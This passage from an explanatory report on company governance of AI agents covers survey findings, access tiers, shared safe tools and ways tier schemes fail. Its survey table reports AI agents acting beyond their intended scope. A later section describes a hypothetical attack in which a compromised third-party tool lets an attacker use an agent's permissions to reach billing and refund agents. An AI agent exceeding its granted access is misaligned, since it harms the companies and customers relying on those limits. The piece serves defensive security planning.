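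To help companies find these agents, Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers. It shows the user a notice to acknowledge and doesn't block anything. In a small test on one computer, it detected all 12 artificial agents in most runs, but only about one scan in three detected an agent that ran intermittently.

Estimates of the harm are weaker. Canale and Soulis cite an IBM estimate that breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI. But IBM sells security products, and organisations with a lot of unapproved software may also have other weaknesses that make a breach expensive. Canale and Soulis also cite a theoretical model in which banning AI tools barely changes the risk.

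### What surveys say about companies' choices

If strict controls were the usual problem, most companies would be holding their agents back. Industry surveys suggest otherwise:

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* | 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and 49% can audit every action |
| Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* | Of 3,600 decision-makers, over half say their AI can act by itself and 87% see a gap in approval and control |
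| Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* | Agents had gone beyond their intended scope at about two-thirds of the companies surveyed |

Security vendors often pay for surveys like these, so the figures call for some caution. The figures also combine very different cases. An agent that summarises public news without sign-off counts the same as one that pays suppliers without it, and an agent may go "out of scope" by reading one unnecessary file. None of these findings shows how much useful work a control prevented.

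*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu. Respondents mostly secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had. The assets least likely to have controls of their own were the software that connects a model to its tools, the data an agent works from and the agent's identity. Yet respondents most often named the data and the identities as their biggest worries. Zeltser and Yu promote their own framework for AI security, but doing so doesn't depend on this result.

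Controls may also be documented but little used in practice. In a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, 50% of security leaders said they had a formal programme for AI risk, compared with 36% of the people doing the daily work, who answered an identically worded question. A security vendor distributes the survey, but marketing doesn't easily explain the gap between the two groups.

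### How much access to allow

The most cautious advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, who said in May 2026 that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should consider whether a simpler solution would do, including dropping a low-value process. Until security practices and standards mature, they advise putting containing risk and being able to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency. Security agencies have reason to lean towards caution, because they have to help deal with breaches but don't lose sales when a company works slowly.

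This advice makes more sense as a rule for organisations starting out than as a permanent limit. The same document later recommends gradually increasing agents' access and requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. Those recommendations seem meant for organisations that go further. Taken literally, the advice would also rule out the shop's customer-service agent, because it reads customers' addresses.

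OpenAI also advises starting with a narrow purpose, but it expects companies to widen an agent's access as they gain evidence that its limits work. Before each expansion, the company should write down how the agent could fail or be abused, what could influence its decisions and which actions need approval. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight. The interviews in Australia support that concern. However, OpenAI sells agents and earns more when customers use them for more work.

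The two positions differ mainly on what should happen after an agent with limited access has worked well for a while. A month without trouble is reasonable evidence that the agent rarely makes ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence about how it handles attacks, since there may not have been any. The shop should therefore widen its agent's access only if the limits have also passed boundary tests and deliberate attacks, and any extra access should be temporary at first.

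Security chiefs have to answer for both breaches and delayed projects. In *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, Townsend (2026) describes them as struggling to stop over-privileged agents from causing unintended harm. The title points to the opposite danger of controlling agents so tightly that they aren't worth having. However, in *AI agents need tighter access controls, say leaders*, Tarre (2026) reports warnings by vendors and security chiefs that companies already give agents broad authority over live systems without clear guardrails. Vendors that sell access controls benefit if companies believe these warnings.

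Others argue that good controls speed up adoption, because they let a security team approve projects it would otherwise refuse. Security Boulevard's *How Runtime Security Can Turn AI Into an Engine for Innovation* (2026) says "the default cannot be to block everything", and recommends checking each action as an agent works. This recommendation is also an argument for buying products that do the checking. Damore (2026), in *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI*, describes a less commercial effort, in which more than 30 security chiefs met weekly and wrote a shared toolkit for adopting agents safely.

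This view has some indirect support. Many respondents to NIST's consultation said that worry about security was holding back adoption, so reducing that worry might help. But their responses don't show that companies with better controls deploy agents sooner. The claim is most convincing for particular limits. For example, the shop could let its agent issue small refunds immediately because a cap keeps the possible loss small. Without the cap, someone would need to approve each refund.

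### Matching controls to what an agent can reach

A company doesn't have to choose one level of strictness for every agent. It can use *tiers*, with light rules for agents that can't reach anything sensitive and strict rules for those near critical assets. A scheme for the shop might look like this:

| Tier | What the agent can do | Example | Conditions for entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open | Use public information and produce drafts | Writes product descriptions | A named owner, an entry in the inventory and an approved platform |
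| 2. Internal | Also read non-sensitive company files, without sending anything out or changing records | Answers staff questions about holiday rules | Tier 1 conditions, ready-made connectors and an automatic check of its permissions |
| 3. Sensitive | Read some personal data, or make small changes that enforced limits cap | Handles customers' questions and refunds | Tier 2 conditions, a threat model, boundary tests, attack tests, logs and a security review |
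| 4. Critical | Reach the whole customer list, move large sums or change live systems | Pays suppliers | Tier 3 conditions, outside approval of each consequential action, a shutdown drill and a senior manager who accepts the remaining risk |

An agent's tier should depend on the most serious thing it can do, even if it rarely does it. The customer-service agent would be in tier 4 instead of tier 3 without its lookup limit and refund cap. This gives its builder a practical reason to add them, since an agent that can do less damage has fewer conditions to meet.

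A strict reading of the agencies' advice would allow agents to go no higher than tier 2. OpenAI's advice would let an agent move higher once the company had tested the agent's limits and approved the change.

Tiers also shorten the queue. In the earlier example, staff propose eight agents each week. If five of them belonged in the first two tiers, where software can check them, the security team would have only three to review and could spend more time on each. If only two belonged there, the team would still have to review six each week and the backlog would keep growing. The company should therefore look at what its staff want to build before deciding where to draw the lines between tiers.

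### Making the safe route the quick one

People are more likely to follow the rules if doing so saves them work. The shop's programmers could build one lookup tool that returns only the current customer's record, test it thoroughly, and offer it to anyone who builds an agent. They could do the same for a capped refund tool, a log that records the task number, and a login that gives each agent its own short-lived credentials. An employee who uses these parts gets a working agent sooner than one who starts from nothing.

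Sharing a tool saves review time when several teams need the same one. If reviewing a new customer-lookup tool takes three days, reviewing ten separately built tools takes 30. Reviewing one shared tool takes three days, plus perhaps half a day for each of the ten agents to check how it uses the tool, or eight days in total. The shared tool needs better testing, though, because a flaw in it would affect all ten agents.

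Employees outside engineering may never see the programmers' tools, so Zeltser recommends building checks, such as searches for exposed passwords and unsafe software packages, into the platforms these employees already use. Some of the Australian organisations offered a secure environment for experiments or connected their approved assistant to internal data, which gave staff something the public tools couldn't.

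When a control blocks something, a clear explanation can keep people from looking for a way around it. OpenAI recommends telling operators which limit stopped the task and what evidence would justify an exception. For example, a clerk who learns that a payment failed because the supplier isn't in the address book can ask someone to add it, but may paste the invoice into a public chatbot if the only message is "request denied".

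### Where tiers fail

An agent's access tends to grow after its first review. The product-description agent might start in tier 1, then gain access to sales figures so that it can mention popular items, and later to customers' reviews and order histories. Because each addition looks small, the shop may not notice that the agent now belongs in tier 3. The agencies recommend regularly comparing the list of approved agents with those running. The shop should also compare each agent's approved permissions with its current ones, and make any new permission expire unless somebody renews it.

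Links between agents can let an attacker bypass the tiers even when each agent's own permissions stay the same. In the agencies' hypothetical example, an agent sorts customer-support requests and looks up account details. The company adds a scheduling tool from another supplier without properly checking its privileges. An attacker breaks into that tool, uses the agent's old permissions to reach account functions, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A tool that might have looked like a tier 1 component therefore gives the attacker a way into tier 4.

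A company can reduce this risk by treating a request from a lower-tier agent as untrusted input and checking it at the higher-tier agent's tools. If the company can't, it should move the lower-tier agent into the higher tier. That rule is safe, but one badly designed link could move a dozen harmless agents into the strictest tier.

People also have an incentive to understate an agent's tier when a higher tier means weeks of review. A manager with a deadline may describe an agent as "read-only" even though its credentials let it change records, or split one sensitive agent into three that each look harmless. Unclear responsibility makes this easier. In Zeltser and Yu's survey, one in eight respondents said their organisation hadn't yet decided who was accountable for AI security decisions.

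It helps if software works out an agent's tier from its actual credentials, tools and connections rather than from a form the builder fills in. The security team can then check a few low-tier agents at random each month, including what those agents could do together. The shop should also avoid judging managers only on how many agents they launch. If the clerk's manager gets a bonus for automating invoices by Friday, somebody else should decide whether the invoice agent belongs in tier 4.
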